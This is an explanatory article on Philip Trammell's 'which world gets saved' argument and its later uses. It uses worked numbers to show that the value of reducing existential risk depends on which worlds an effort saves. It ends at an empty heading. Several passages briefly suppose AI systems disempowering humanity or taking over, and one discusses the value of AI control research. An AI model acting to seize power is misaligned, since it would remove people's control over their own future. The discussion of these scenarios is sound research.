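# "Which World Gets Saved": how selection effects change the value of reducing extinction risk

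## The argument Trammell made in 2018

In November 2018, the economist Philip Trammell published *Which World Gets Saved*, a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum. People usually value an effort to prevent human extinction by multiplying the chance that it prevents extinction by the value of the future that would follow. Trammell argued that this can give the wrong value, because the effort makes a difference only in worlds where the catastrophe would otherwise have happened, and the futures of those worlds may be better or worse than average.

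The post belongs to a debate within longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are the most important consideration, or among the most important, in choosing what to do. *A Research Agenda for the Global Priorities Institute* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2019), which Trammell co-wrote, defines longtermism more strictly, as the view that the differences in value between the actions we could take today depend mainly on their effects on the very long-term future.

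Nobody knows how the future will go, so longtermists usually reason in terms of expected value. They multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. A future with an even chance of being worth 100 or nothing has an expected value of 50. A "world" here means one of the ways things might be, given what we do not know, rather than a planet or a parallel universe.

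Trammell used the term "existential risk", or "x-risk", for an event that would reduce the value of future human civilisation to roughly zero. Examples include extinction and a war that permanently returned humanity to Stone Age conditions.

The case for working on such risks rests on how much there is to lose. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013) supposed that the Earth will stay habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time. That would allow at least 10¹⁶ human lives of normal length. Reducing the risk of losing them by a millionth of one percentage point (one in a hundred million) would then save a hundred million lives in expectation. This figure excludes anyone who might live beyond the Earth.

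Bostrom had already concluded from sums like these that utilitarians, who want to maximise expected total wellbeing, could simplify this aim to the maxim "Minimize existential risk!" An earlier paper, Bostrom (2002), *Existential Risks*, contains a milder version called Maxipok: maximise the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. Bostrom presented Maxipok as a rule of thumb and said that it has exceptions.

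By 2018 two objections to this reasoning were already common, and Trammell began with them. One is that the future may contain more pain than pleasure, in which case prolonging it does no good, at least for a utilitarian. The other is that money and effort may do more good by improving the future than by reducing the risk of extinction, perhaps through better global institutions or faster economic growth. Longtermists call a lasting improvement of this kind, given that civilisation survives, a trajectory change. Nick Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, had argued that the enormous size of the future is a reason to care about anything that affects humanity's long-term potential, not only existential risk. Trammell later illustrated the second objection with an example in which the resources that would cut existential risk by 0.001% might instead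 make the future 0.002% better, conditional on survival.

Trammell's own point holds even if both objections fail. Suppose the future is good on average and nobody has a better use for the money. The future may still not be good in the worlds that a given effort saves, meaning those in which the catastrophe would have happened without the effort. The value of the effort depends on the average value of the future over those worlds only. This conditional expected value may be far from the average over all worlds, and it will differ from one risk to another. Trammell reported that he had put the idea to the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord, and that both said they had not thought of it and found it a good point.

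### Peaceful worlds, violent worlds and the fuse

The post develops one example, about human psychology. The psychologist Steven Pinker has argued that violence has been declining over history, and we do not know how far the decline can go. In a comment that December, Trammell spelled out the two hypotheses he had in mind. Under the first, violence has no hard lower limit, and social and technological progress will eventually bring perfect peace. Under the second, there is a limit, and humanity can never get below, say, one world war per century.

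Now suppose that the future is very good if the first hypothesis is true, but worse than nothing if the second is, because wars and mass torture will then keep recurring for as long as there are people. Human rage might also end civilisation, and this is much more likely if the second hypothesis is true. In this extreme case, the chance that a war will end civilisation is a consolation. Trammell compared it to a "fuse", which cuts the power before the house burns down with the family inside.

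An asteroid, by contrast, is as likely to hit a peaceful world as a violent one, so the worlds that asteroid deflection saves are average ones. Someone who thinks the peaceful hypothesis is more likely, and so expects the future to be good overall, has good reason to support asteroid deflection. The same person might oppose the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear dangers, because the worlds it saves are disproportionately violent.

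Some readers had trouble with the step that leads to this odd conclusion. One asked whether Trammell was thinking of a civilisation that narrowly survives a pandemic and then sinks into permanent chaos. His reply, in December 2018, is the clearest statement of the argument. He wrote that bunkers full of canned beans would save the world only after bombs had destroyed most of it, and nobody would expect much of the future after that. This is an extreme case of his point, which also applies to an effort that keeps the bombs from falling at all. Such an effort saves the world only if there would have been a nuclear war without it. So if your effort prevented the war, you probably live in a world more prone to nuclear war than you had thought, which is a bad sign for the future.

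Trammell added that the reasoning holds even if we never learn whether the effort made the difference. The condition picks out the worlds in which the effort had an effect, and only those worlds can count for or against it.

A comparison that is not Trammell's may help. A marriage counsellor whose advice was the only thing that prevented a divorce has probably saved a more troubled marriage than most, whereas a passer-by who pulls one of the spouses out of the way of a falling tree has saved an average one. We should therefore expect less happiness to come from the counsellor's rescue than from the passer-by's.

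The post contains two conclusions that require very different assumptions. The strong conclusion is that preventing some catastrophes does harm, which requires the worlds saved to have futures that are worse than nothing on average. The weak conclusion is that some existential risks deserve more effort than others, all else equal, because the worlds saved from them have better prospects. This requires only that whatever makes a catastrophe likely also tends to make the future somewhat better or worse, so a person can accept it while believing that every future in which humanity survives is good.

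How much of this was new to a follower of Bostrom depends partly on the definition of "existential risk". Trammell's covers only events that leave the future worth about nothing. Bostrom's also includes outcomes in which humanity survives but permanently and drastically falls short of its potential. By that definition, a world that escapes nuclear war only to go through endless wars and torture has not had an okay outcome, so rescuing it does not count as a success under Maxipok. Bostrom also noted in 2013 that an existential catastrophe is not by definition bad all things considered. A careful user of Maxipok would therefore already have some protection against the strong conclusion, but not against the weak one, because Maxipok treats all okay outcomes alike, whether the future is mediocre or splendid.

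### The arithmetic

Trammell gave no formula. The one that follows is an illustration, as are all the numbers, and neither comes from his post.

Take a single world. Let V be the value of its future if civilisation survives, and let a catastrophe leave a value of zero. If the risk of catastrophe is r, the expected value of that world's future is (1 − r)V. An effort that lowers the risk from r to r − d raises this to (1 − r + d)V, a gain of dV. Both d and V may differ from world to world, and we do not know which world is ours, so we take the average over all of them:

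E[dV] = E[d]E[V] + Cov(d, V)

The first term on the right is the usual calculation, which multiplies the average reduction in risk by the average value of the future. Trammell's argument concerns the second term, the covariance, which measures whether the effort tends to reduce risk more in worlds with good futures or in worlds with bad ones. If the effort works equally well everywhere, the covariance is zero and the usual calculation is correct. If it reduces risk more in worlds with poor futures, the covariance is negative and the usual calculation overstates the effort's value. The strong conclusion follows if the covariance is negative enough to make the whole sum negative.

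Dividing the gain by E[d] gives the value of the effort per unit of risk removed. This is the average of V with each world weighted by its probability times its d, which is the average over saved worlds. If the effort removes the same fraction of the risk in every world, say a tenth, then d is proportional to r, and this becomes the average of V over the worlds where the catastrophe would have struck.

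Now put numbers on the psychology example, taking each risk alone.

| | Peaceful worlds | Violent worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 60% | 40% |
| Value of the future | +100 | −50 |
| Risk from asteroids | equal | equal |
| Risk from war | 1% | 20% |

The average future is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 50 = +40. Asteroids strike both kinds of world equally often, so worlds saved from asteroids are also worth +40 on average.

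The chance that the world is peaceful and would have a catastrophic war is 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006. The chance that it is violent and would have one is 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.08. Violent worlds therefore make up 0.08 / 0.086, or 93%, of the worlds that war would destroy. An effort that removes a fixed fraction of the risk of war saves the two kinds of world in the same proportions, so the average value of what it saves is about −40, compared with +40 for the future as a whole.

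If violent worlds are instead worth +20, every surviving future is worth having. The average future is then worth 68, as is the average world saved from an asteroid, while worlds saved from war are worth about 26. Preventing war is good in this version, but removing a point of war risk does less than 40% as much good as removing a point of asteroid risk. This is the weak conclusion, and it could easily be outweighed in practice, since the risk of war in these numbers averages 8.6%, and a large risk may offer many more points to remove.

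With the other numbers fixed, preventing war does harm once the value of violent worlds falls below −7.5, because the worlds saved from war then have negative value on average. The average future stays positive until that value falls below −150. A person can therefore be confidently optimistic about the future and still be close to the strong conclusion about one particular risk, if that risk is concentrated enough in the bad worlds.

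MacAskill and Trammell later did this kind of calculation for a well-run and a badly run world in *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), a supplement they wrote for the research organisation Forethought.

### Where the effort works

The formula contains d, the amount of risk that the effort removes, and not r, the amount of risk there is. Across possible worlds, d is roughly proportional to r only if the effort removes a similar fraction of the risk in each world, and many efforts do not. So even if war is concentrated in violent worlds, the worlds saved by an effort to prevent war may not be mainly violent ones.

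A commenter on the post objected that much of the danger from nuclear weapons comes from accidents, and that an accidental war would not show that humanity has a violent future ahead of it. Trammell largely accepted this, replying that much of the Nuclear Threat Initiative's work should also make accidents less likely, so there might not be much difference between the initiative and asteroid deflection. But he maintained that as long as some of the work aims to prevent deliberate war, it still disproportionately saves violent worlds, and that this could in principle change which of the two is more valuable.

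With the numbers above, one programme to prevent war can be beneficial and another harmful. Suppose that the 1% risk of war in peaceful worlds is all accidental, and that the 20% in violent worlds consists of 1% accidental and 19% deliberate. A programme that halves the risk of accidents, for instance with better warning systems, removes half a percentage point in both kinds of world. Its covariance is zero, and the worlds it saves are worth +40 on average, as with asteroids, although nearly all of the risk of war is in the violent worlds. If the programme also reduces deliberate war, it becomes harmful once the fraction of deliberate risk it removes is more than about a tenth of the fraction of accidental risk it removes. A programme that halves accidental risk would therefore be harmful if it also prevented more than about one deliberate war in twenty. The exact threshold is specific to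 this example.

Considering each risk alone is also a simplification, since a world that escapes an asteroid may still destroy itself in a war. If saved worlds then face the war risks in the table, the average world saved from an asteroid is worth about 43 instead of 40, because war would cut short some of the bad futures.

Other efforts begin far "upstream", in Trammell's word, such as a campaign to make people generally more cooperative and peace-loving. Such a campaign can prevent a war only if it first changes people. Trammell asked how strongly that success would suggest that the saved world will have a great future. If it is good evidence, the covariance may well be positive. The campaign may also improve V directly in worlds that were never going to have a catastrophic war, a benefit the formula leaves out.

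Trammell also raised a question about decision theory. Under evidential decision theory, we judge an act partly by what we learn about the world from doing it, whereas under causal decision theory we judge it only by its effects. Suppose that preventing a particular catastrophe would, in expectation, do more harm than good, but that seeing yourself work to prevent it would be a hopeful sign about the future, perhaps because it shows that people are willing to make the effort. The work could then be justified under evidential decision theory but not under causal decision theory. Trammell did not say which theory he favoured, and in the comments he declined to say what counts as evidence for what, for fear of starting "a big decision theory debate".

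Estimating the conditional expected values is the harder problem. Trammell asked in the post how we should generate them all, but he offered no method. His psychology example depends on the assumption that a single fact about people determines both how likely they are to destroy themselves and how they will live for ages afterwards. Readers soon challenged this assumption, arguing that human nature can change. Trammell replied that beliefs about technology, among many other things, could link the risk of extinction to the quality of the future just as well.

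## Replies and uses, 2018 to mid-2025

Within hours of the post going up, a commenter argued that we hardly need to think about which world we are saving, because we can mostly judge how good the long-run future will be from general considerations. The commenter's reasons were that agents tend to seek what makes them happier, that there is little reason to think pain is easier to create than pleasure, and that people will probably use rewards and recreation more than punishment and torture. If so, minimising existential risk is still a fair simplification of maximising utility. The commenter granted that all of these claims needed supporting arguments.

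Trammell replied that this might well be right. But until someone had done the analysis, he thought "properly analyze the considerations" was a better simplification, unless one is very confident or thinks doom is very near. The next comment suggested that, if doom is near, some people should do the philosophy while most work on preventing the catastrophes that would end it, and Trammell agreed.

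The commenter's considerations mainly support a high average value for the future, which Trammell had already allowed. To make the choice of world unimportant, the commenter would have to show that surviving futures are all about equally good, or that their differences in value have nothing to do with risk. The considerations do count against the strong conclusion, that preventing some catastrophes does harm, because few saved worlds can be worse than nothing if nearly every surviving future is good. The weak conclusion, that some risks deserve more effort than others, requires only that good futures vary somewhat in value.

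Another reader asked whether the idea was a kind of mission hedging, in which a donor invests to have more money in situations where money does the most for the cause. Trammell had not thought of the connection but liked it. He wrote that we want our "investments" in reducing risk to pay off more in the worlds where they will be more valuable.

### Whether people can change

The psychology example drew heavier criticism. A commenter in December 2018 argued that it assumes a fixed human nature. The person who would have started the war may have been unusual, or may have been reacting to an unusual situation. Even if violent tendencies are common and stable today, later generations may be able to change them. The commenter noted that culture affects even how susceptible people are to optical illusions. They thought we might have very successful ways of tempering violence within decades and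 could do far more over centuries, if necessary by changing our biology. They compared giving Trammell's argument too much weight to letting a child keep a gun on the grounds that, if something goes wrong, the child would always have been reckless anyway.

Trammell called this a good argument against giving his example much weight, though not against the general point. The critic answered that most other links between risk and the value of the future, such as the way technology develops, also depend on psychology. Physics may limit what technology can do, but people determine whether it is used well and whether institutions work.

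The illustrative table in the previous section, in which violent worlds are worth −50 and peaceful ones +100, can be used to estimate how much this matters. If a violent world has more than about a 28% chance of outgrowing its violence and becoming worth +100 too, preventing war does good on average. At 50%, worlds saved from war are worth about 30 on average, while the average future is worth 70. Moderate optimism about human change is therefore enough to reject the strong conclusion, but rejecting the weak one takes a great deal of optimism. Even if people could change for the better, they might not, and a world on the brink of war may be worse than others at deciding how to reshape human nature.

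The objection that many catastrophes would be accidents, which Trammell largely accepted, also weakens the link between risk and value. Some link remains, because a civilisation that keeps its missiles ready to launch on a false alarm is careless, and carelessness could spoil the future in other ways. The critic of the psychology example answered this point too, arguing that short-sightedness now would not show that we are irredeemably short-sighted.

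Another early commenter described a selection effect that does not depend on how pleasant life will be. If a programme against bioterrorism really does prevent extinction, we should think it more likely that some people want to cause massive harm and are able to. The commenter concluded that it may be better to work on methods that stop such people whatever technology they use than on methods specific to today's biology. Others in the thread disagreed about how common these people are. One cited Pinker's argument that individual terrorism has been rare even though it is very easy. Another replied, drawing on the writer Phil Torres, that history is a poor guide because technology keeps lowering the competence an attacker needs.

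If saved worlds are more dangerous than average, they also have shorter futures. Suppose that half of all worlds face a 1% risk of extinction every century and half face 20%, and that a century is equally good in both. A safe world that survives this century will last another 99 on average, and a dangerous one another 4, so the average across both groups is about 51. But an effort that removes the same fraction of this century's risk everywhere saves twenty dangerous worlds for every safe one, and the worlds it saves last fewer than 9 more centuries on average. This assumes that the risk never falls. If dangerous worlds usually become safe within a few centuries, most of the difference disappears.

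### Improving people first

Cameron Meyer Shorb thought the post misdescribed Pinker. On Meyer Shorb's reading, Pinker accepts that much in human psychology inclines us to violence, and credits the decline in violence mainly to social developments such as trade, better norms and the growing power of women. On this view, it matters how far these developments will go, because we should be much keener to save a world that keeps growing more compassionate than one where progress stops, or comes too slowly to prevent huge new sources of suffering.

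Meyer Shorb therefore recommended moral circle expansion, getting people to consider the interests of more kinds of beings. It aims to make the world more worth saving rather than to change the probability of extinction. Trammell agreed that it seemed good and added that it might reduce existential risk, since a more compassionate world would have fewer wars. Because it can lower the risk only by first succeeding in other ways, he wrote, "it disproportionately saves 'good worlds' in the end".

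With the same illustrative numbers, a treaty that cuts a violent world's risk of catastrophic war from 20% to 1% without changing its people raises the chance of survival by 19 percentage points. That world's future is worth −50, so the treaty causes a loss of 9.5. If a campaign achieves the same cut by making people peaceful, the future is worth +100 and the extra survival is worth 19. The campaign also improves the future in the 80% of cases where this world would have survived anyway, which is worth another 120. But a campaign to change how people think may be much less likely to succeed than a treaty, and its supporters have to weigh that against the larger benefit.

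### Your own choice as evidence

The commenter who raised accidents also asked whether our choosing to restrain malicious actors is evidence that people will keep restraining them in future. The answer depends on whether we follow evidential or causal decision theory.

Suppose you are deciding whether to run a programme that would halve the risk of war, and you think your world is equally likely to be conscientious or careless.

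| | Conscientious world | Careless world |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the future | +100 | −50 |
| Risk without the programme | 1% | 20% |
| Risk with the programme | 0.5% | 10% |

The programme's causal effects are worth 0.5 × 0.005 × 100 in the conscientious case and 0.5 × 0.10 × (−50) in the careless case, for a total of −2.25. Under causal decision theory, you should therefore not run it.

But suppose that people in your position run the programme in 80% of conscientious worlds and only 20% of careless ones. If you run it, your world is 80% likely to be conscientious, and the expected value of the future is 70.6. If you decline, your world is 80% likely to be careless, and the expected value is −12.2. Under evidential decision theory, you should compare these two values and therefore run the programme.

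A causal decision theorist will reply that your choice does not make anyone else conscientious. Even if you are 80% sure that your world is conscientious, the programme still lowers expected value by 0.6. An evidential decision theorist will reply that you should do whatever gives you the best expectations. Even weak evidence can make the two theories disagree. In this example, they disagree if running the programme raises your confidence in a conscientious world from 50% to 50.8% and declining lowers it to 49.2%. But if you already know what sort of person you are, you may learn almost nothing about the world from acting in character.

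In January 2022 Lukas Gloor, who had written about priorities for people mainly concerned with preventing suffering, returned to the thread. He wondered whether it was "a bit fishy" to imagine only the worlds where one's contribution is pivotal, and thought the post's remarks on evidential reasoning hinted at this. Imagining only those worlds doesn't require evidential decision theory. The causal calculation above gives each world its original probability, and worlds where the programme changes nothing can be ignored because they add zero. A voter does the same thing when asking what would happen if the election were tied.

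### The option to stop later

According to what longtermists call the option value argument, someone worried about saving a bad world can leave the decision to later generations, who will know more. Extinction is irreversible, but if humanity survives and its future turns out to be bad, people can still end it. If the argument works, a saved world can't turn out much worse than extinction, and the strong conclusion fails.

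An October 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, argues that the option value argument fails in dystopias, the worlds that cause the worry. People in a dystopia would probably be unable or unwilling to reflect carefully and agree to stop, and a world where they could and would do so would probably not be a dystopia. The post cites Trammell's argument as a further reason to doubt that preventing extinction also prevents suffering on a vast scale.

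It draws on earlier writers who made similar points. Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz argued in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* that people good enough to give up settling space for moral reasons would probably have settled it fairly well, and that most of the expected harm comes from futures under indifferent or malicious control. Anthony DiGiovanni added in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* that once civilisations have spread across space, the distances between them could make it very hard to coordinate.

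In Trammell's argument, efforts to prevent war mostly save violent worlds, which are the least likely to have the option of ending themselves if they turn out badly. With the numbers in the original table, option value would make preventing war beneficial only if violent worlds could be relied on to end themselves at least 85% of the time, without causing any harm first. A society that keeps having world wars seems unlikely to be that scrupulous.

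The argument still has some force. Gloor, whom the post also quotes, thought that option value raises the importance of preventing extinction "quite a bit", partly because our descendants may learn things that change how we should think about the worst risks. But a commenter on the post replied that even a reflective humanity might choose badly, for instance by endorsing harsh retribution or accepting enormous suffering for the sake of enormous benefits. Keeping options open may also be worth less to us if the people who will choose don't share our values. The post recommends spending some effort on making the future better if humanity survives, but it does not recommend increasing the risk of extinction.

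### Whether anyone can estimate the values

All these calculations require estimates of the value of futures that nobody has seen. One commenter in 2018 doubted that the question was worth more than a few days' study, because it would soon lead to others, such as whether a society recovering from a biological attack would be better or worse placed to build a great future. Gloor said in 2022 that he used the reasoning "in a bunch of places" but was not sure it had ever led him to useful conclusions. He also suggested, half in jest, a "which world gets saved" argument against such arguments. They are useful in worlds where we start out very uncertain, he reasoned, and it is hard to do much good in those worlds.

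In a June 2024 comment on *S-risks, X-risks, and Ideal Futures*, Vasco Grilo argued that preventing extinction need not make astronomically valuable futures much more likely. By default, he would expect probability to move from extinction to nearby outcomes that are only slightly better. This would lower the value of preventing any catastrophe, and the argument doesn't rely on claims about psychology. It seems doubtful as a general rule, though, because deflecting an asteroid leaves civilisation with the same prospects it had before.

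The more radical response is to stop insisting on precise probabilities. In *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, Jesse Clifton gives the example of a friend who says the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.50496847, which most people would find silly. Clifton argues that most of us therefore already accept some limit on how precise beliefs should be, and that the real dispute is over how much imprecision a given question calls for.

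*Should you go with your best guess?* (DiGiovanni 2025) sets out what to do if the imprecision is severe. We can represent our beliefs with a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and prefer one action to another only if it has higher expected value under every distribution in the set. DiGiovanni lists Trammell's argument among several cases where it may be appealing to suspend judgment about whether reducing an existential risk does good, but is not confident that we should.

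Applied to the war example, this might mean that some distributions put the average value of violent worlds at −50 and others at +20. The average world saved from war is then worth anything from −40 to +26, so whether preventing war is good remains undetermined. Slightly encouraging news that raised both ends of the range by 2 would not settle the question, because the range would still include zero. But someone who had thought the good and harm exactly equal would support prevention after the same news.

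DiGiovanni argues against averaging the distributions because the weights would be as arbitrary as the single estimate we refused to make, and even equal weights can give different answers depending on how we set up the problem. Skilled forecasters beat chance with precise estimates on murky geopolitical questions, but DiGiovanni sees no direct evidence that their skill extends to the far future.

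Critics also object that the rule permits almost anything. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen has argued that, if we count every long-run effect, the rule doesn't settle whether to give to a charity that distributes bednets or one that grants wishes to sick children. Some philosophers think this refutes imprecise beliefs. DiGiovanni instead blames the aim of promoting the total good of the whole future, and says that other moral reasons can settle what to do.

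DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that the problem is worse. There are many possible futures that nobody has thought of, and the ones we have thought of are crude categories that cover very different outcomes. They are also a biased sample, because what occurs to us depends on our interests and whom we happen to talk to.

The post works through a case about AI control, research on keeping AI systems from doing damage even if they have bad aims. In its example, such research makes it 2 percentage points less likely that AI systems disempower humans and settle space with their own values, and 1 point more likely that fairly benevolent humans settle it. DiGiovanni puts the value of the humans' future anywhere from 0.2 to 2, and that of the AI systems' future anywhere from 0 to 1. If the AI systems' future is worth 0.7, the research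 has a net value of +0.0058 when the humans' future is worth 2 and −0.0122 when it is worth 0.2, with everything else the same. DiGiovanni says the numbers come "out of thin air" and argues that we have no good reason to narrow them. The sign here depends on the value of what follows if the effort succeeds, the kind of number Trammell asked for in 2018.

Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argued in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) that no plausible degree of imprecision would undermine the case for longtermism. DiGiovanni thinks they greatly underestimate how longtermist efforts can backfire. In *Cluelessness* (2026), DiGiovanni restated the argument and answered many critics, and the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* invited more criticism that August.

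If DiGiovanni is right, the problem extends beyond Trammell's argument to the usual calculation, which also needs a value for the future. The value of deflecting asteroids is then in doubt along with that of preventing war. The weak conclusion may even hold up better than the usual calculation. Suppose that every distribution in the set makes violent worlds worse than peaceful ones and more prone to war, while asteroids strike both equally. Then removing a point of asteroid risk is better than removing a point of war risk under every distribution, even if nobody can say whether either does any good. But this ranking holds only as long as the distributions agree. It would be undone by one credible distribution in which violent worlds have the better futures, perhaps because the fear of war drives nations to build better institutions.

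## The 2025 model by MacAskill and Trammell

In August 2025 MacAskill and Trammell turned the 2018 argument into a small formal model, in *The Basic Case for Better Futures*. It supplements a series of Forethought essays called *Better Futures*, which asks whether people who care about the long-term future should put more of their effort into making it good, rather than only making sure that there is one. In the model,

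value of the future ≈ S × F

Surviving (S) is the probability that we avoid a near-total loss of the future's value this century. Flourishing (F) is the expected value of the future if we do. Extinction has a value of 0, and the best feasible future has a value of 1. "Best feasible" means at the 99.99th percentile of what you think might happen.

A future counts as a failure to survive if its value is locked in to within a tenth of a percentage point of zero. A takeover by AI systems that produce nothing of value therefore lowers S, even if they keep some humans around. Futures full of suffering come under F instead.

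The formula leaves out the chance that a civilisation that survives this century will also survive later ones. MacAskill and Trammell assume that we can't affect that chance and that it is the same whatever we do now. Including it would multiply the value of every option by the same number, so it wouldn't change which option is best.

### Why flourishing looks like the larger problem

Suppose S is 80% and F is 10%. The future is then worth 8% of the best feasible one. Eliminating the risk would raise this to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk.

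An F of 10% is less gloomy than it may sound, because a society that most of us would call a utopia could still score close to zero if far better ones were possible. Other essays in the series argue that the best futures are a narrow target that people are unlikely to hit by default.

In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, the post that launched the series, MacAskill (2025) warned that the argument fails for anyone who thinks catastrophe is very likely. One commenter, Seth Herd, replied that the people who have studied AI alignment longest put the danger far above 10%. Even so, non-flourishing is the larger problem whenever S is greater than F. With F at 10%, the risk of catastrophe would have to exceed 90% to reverse the comparison, and at a risk of 50%, non-flourishing is still nine times as large a problem. A critic would do better to challenge the low figure for F, since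 the ratio falls to 1.9 when MacAskill and Trammell try an S of 65% and an F of 50%. At the other end of their range, with S at 99% and F at 1%, the ratio is 9,801. Their own guess is around 100.

### The discount on saved worlds

MacAskill and Trammell use Trammell's point as a further argument for flourishing. Forethought's lead essay, *Introducing Better Futures*, credits it to the 2018 post. The simple comparison values an extra chance of survival at the overall average of F. MacAskill and Trammell argue that expected F given that you raised S should usually be lower than that average, because a high-risk world is probably "a shambles in other ways, too". They acknowledge possible exceptions, such as very efficient AI algorithms that make takeover more likely and also make the best futures better, but they think the case for a discount is stronger.

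Their example has two equally likely states. In a well-run world, F is 19% and the risk of existential catastrophe is 2%. In a badly run world, F is 1% and the risk is 38%. The average F is 10% and the average risk is 20%, as before.

Now suppose you learn that a catastrophe would have happened without your work. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the world is badly run is

(0.5 × 0.38) / (0.5 × 0.38 + 0.5 × 0.02) = 0.19 / 0.20 = 95%

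Expected F is then 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9%, so raising S is worth about a fifth of what it seemed worth when we valued survival at 10%.

MacAskill and Trammell see no strong argument for a matching discount on raising F. One possible argument is that if your work was needed to make the future better, nobody else was going to do it, which may also be a sign of a badly-run world. But in this example the discount would be small. Even if work on flourishing succeeded only in badly-run worlds, its benefits would arrive 62% of the time instead of 80%, a loss of less than a quarter. The discount on raising S is larger because F is nineteen times as high in one state as in the other, while S is less than twice as high.

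The size of the discount on survival work is much less certain. The tests below are illustrations and don't come from the supplement. They also correct the average F of 10% in the original example. F should be the value of the future given survival, and well-run worlds survive more often, so they make up 61% of survivors rather than half. This raises the average F among survivors to 12.0% and makes the discount in the original example about 6.3-fold.

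| Risk in well-run and badly-run worlds | What the effort does | Average F among survivors | Average F in saved worlds | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% and 38% | Removes the same fraction of the risk in both | 12.0% | 1.9% | 6.3-fold |
| 15% and 25% | Removes the same fraction of the risk in both | 10.6% | 7.75% | 1.4-fold |
| 2% and 38% | Removes the same number of percentage points in both | 12.0% | 10% | 1.2-fold |
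| 2% and 38% | Removes twice as many points in well-run worlds | 12.0% | 13% | None |

The average risk is 20% in every row. The large discount in the first row comes from assuming that badly run worlds are nineteen times as dangerous as well run ones. If they are less than twice as dangerous, as in the second row, most of the discount disappears.

The value of reducing risk also depends on which worlds the effort works in, as the covariance rule for the 2018 argument implies. Safety research might reduce risk mainly in worlds where competent governments and companies pay attention to it. It could then save better worlds than average, even though most catastrophes happen in badly run ones. MacAskill and Trammell present the risks in their example as illustrative and give no evidence for them, so the fivefold figure shows how large the effect could be and isn't an estimate of its actual size.

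### Danger in later centuries

In a footnote, MacAskill and Trammell add that saved worlds will probably also face more danger later, which would shorten their futures.

The footnote refers to work by the philosopher David Thorstad. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, used a simple model in which every century has the same value v and the same risk of extinction r. The chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)ⁱ. Adding up the value of all future centuries, each multiplied by the chance of surviving it, gives

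value of the future = v(1 − r)/r

The future is worth four times as much as one century if the risk is 20% per century, and 999 times as much if the risk is 0.1%.

In this model, surviving the present century is worth v/r, including the value of the century itself. An effort that removes a fraction f of this century's risk therefore gains f × r × v/r = fv, which doesn't depend on the level of risk. Halving a 20% risk is worth half a century of human life, and so is halving a 2% risk. A higher risk makes the effort more likely to prevent extinction, but it reduces the value of surviving in the same proportion, because the expected future is shorter.

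Thorstad treats r as known, but the selection effect appears when r is unknown. In the earlier illustration, half of all worlds face a 1% risk each century and half face 20%. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 0.1v in both kinds of world, and therefore on average. Multiplying a tenth of the average risk by the average value of surviving would give 0.55v, more than five times too much.

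### JackM and existential security

A commenter called JackM thought the model's standard for survival was too low, because getting through this century isn't enough if we go extinct in a later one. JackM argued that we need existential security, a state in which the risk is permanently very low, and that we may be much further from that than from surviving until 2100.

MacAskill gave three answers. First, high long-term risk reduces the value of raising S and the value of raising F equally, so it doesn't affect the comparison between them. Second, if we can reduce long-term risk, the work of doing so will probably look more like work on flourishing, such as making human decisions wiser and more competent. Third, the future is probably very long if we get through the next century.

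The answer about equal reductions holds only if later risk is the same in saved worlds as in other surviving worlds. The supplement's footnotes suggest that later risk is higher in saved worlds, which would make survival work look even worse.

MacAskill supported the claim that the future is probably long by quoting Carl Shulman's response to *The discount rate is not zero*, a post estimating that humanity can expect another 8,200 years. Shulman thought extinction risk would quite likely approach zero within a few centuries. Wealth and technology would protect us from natural disasters, cheap detection and sterilisation would stop engineered diseases, and settlements in space would survive local disasters. Aligned AI systems would hold off misaligned ones and could enforce treaties against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. If we are more than 50% likely to reach such a state,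 the expected future is enormous, even if we are quite likely to fail.

Shulman's argument would remove much of the discount for later danger. Suppose that the 1% and 20% risks last only two centuries after this one and then disappear. A dangerous world that we save now has a 64% chance of reaching safety, compared with 98% for a safer one. Saved worlds as a group are only about a fifth less likely to reach safety than worlds in general.

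Thorstad agrees that a short dangerous period followed by very low risk would make preventing catastrophe much more valuable. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% afterwards, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 16 centuries of human life. If the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries, the same reduction is worth less than half a century. Thorstad doubts the danger will pass so quickly. People who think the risk is high usually blame powerful new technology, and future technology will be more powerful. But *High risk, low reward*, the later version of the paper, sets aside the possibility that AI will end the dangerous period, and much of Shulman's argument depends on that possibility.

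JackM also objected more directly to the discount on saved worlds, arguing that the relevant question is how good the future will be after we achieve existential security, not after we prevent one catastrophe. Security should take a great deal of coordination, so a world that achieves it has probably solved other problems too. JackM granted that a world could also become secure through total surveillance and be a bad place to live, so it matters how security is achieved.

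This is a good argument about work that brings security, but it doesn't reduce the discount on work that only prevents the next catastrophe. Suppose, as in the supplement's example, that well-run worlds have a 90% chance of eventually becoming secure and badly-run worlds 30%. Among saved worlds that become secure, average F rises from 1.9% to about 3.5%, as JackM would expect. But two thirds of saved worlds never become secure. If those count as worth nothing, the average saved world is worth 1.1% and the average surviving world 10.6%, so the discount grows from about sixfold to more than ninefold.

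Two other commenters doubted that lasting security requires a wiser civilisation. Arepo argued that spreading to other planets would do more for security than "wisdom", which is hard to define. If each settlement independently has a 10% chance of dying out in some period, the chance that three all do is 0.1%. The chance is higher for dangers that can spread between settlements, as a hostile AI system might. Michael Dickens thought that if we survived an AI system, it could work out how to keep us safe, provided it didn't also enable a permanent dictatorship. If either is right, a fairly mediocre civilisation could become secure, which would weaken JackM's reason for expecting secure worlds to be good.

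### Saved worlds with negative value

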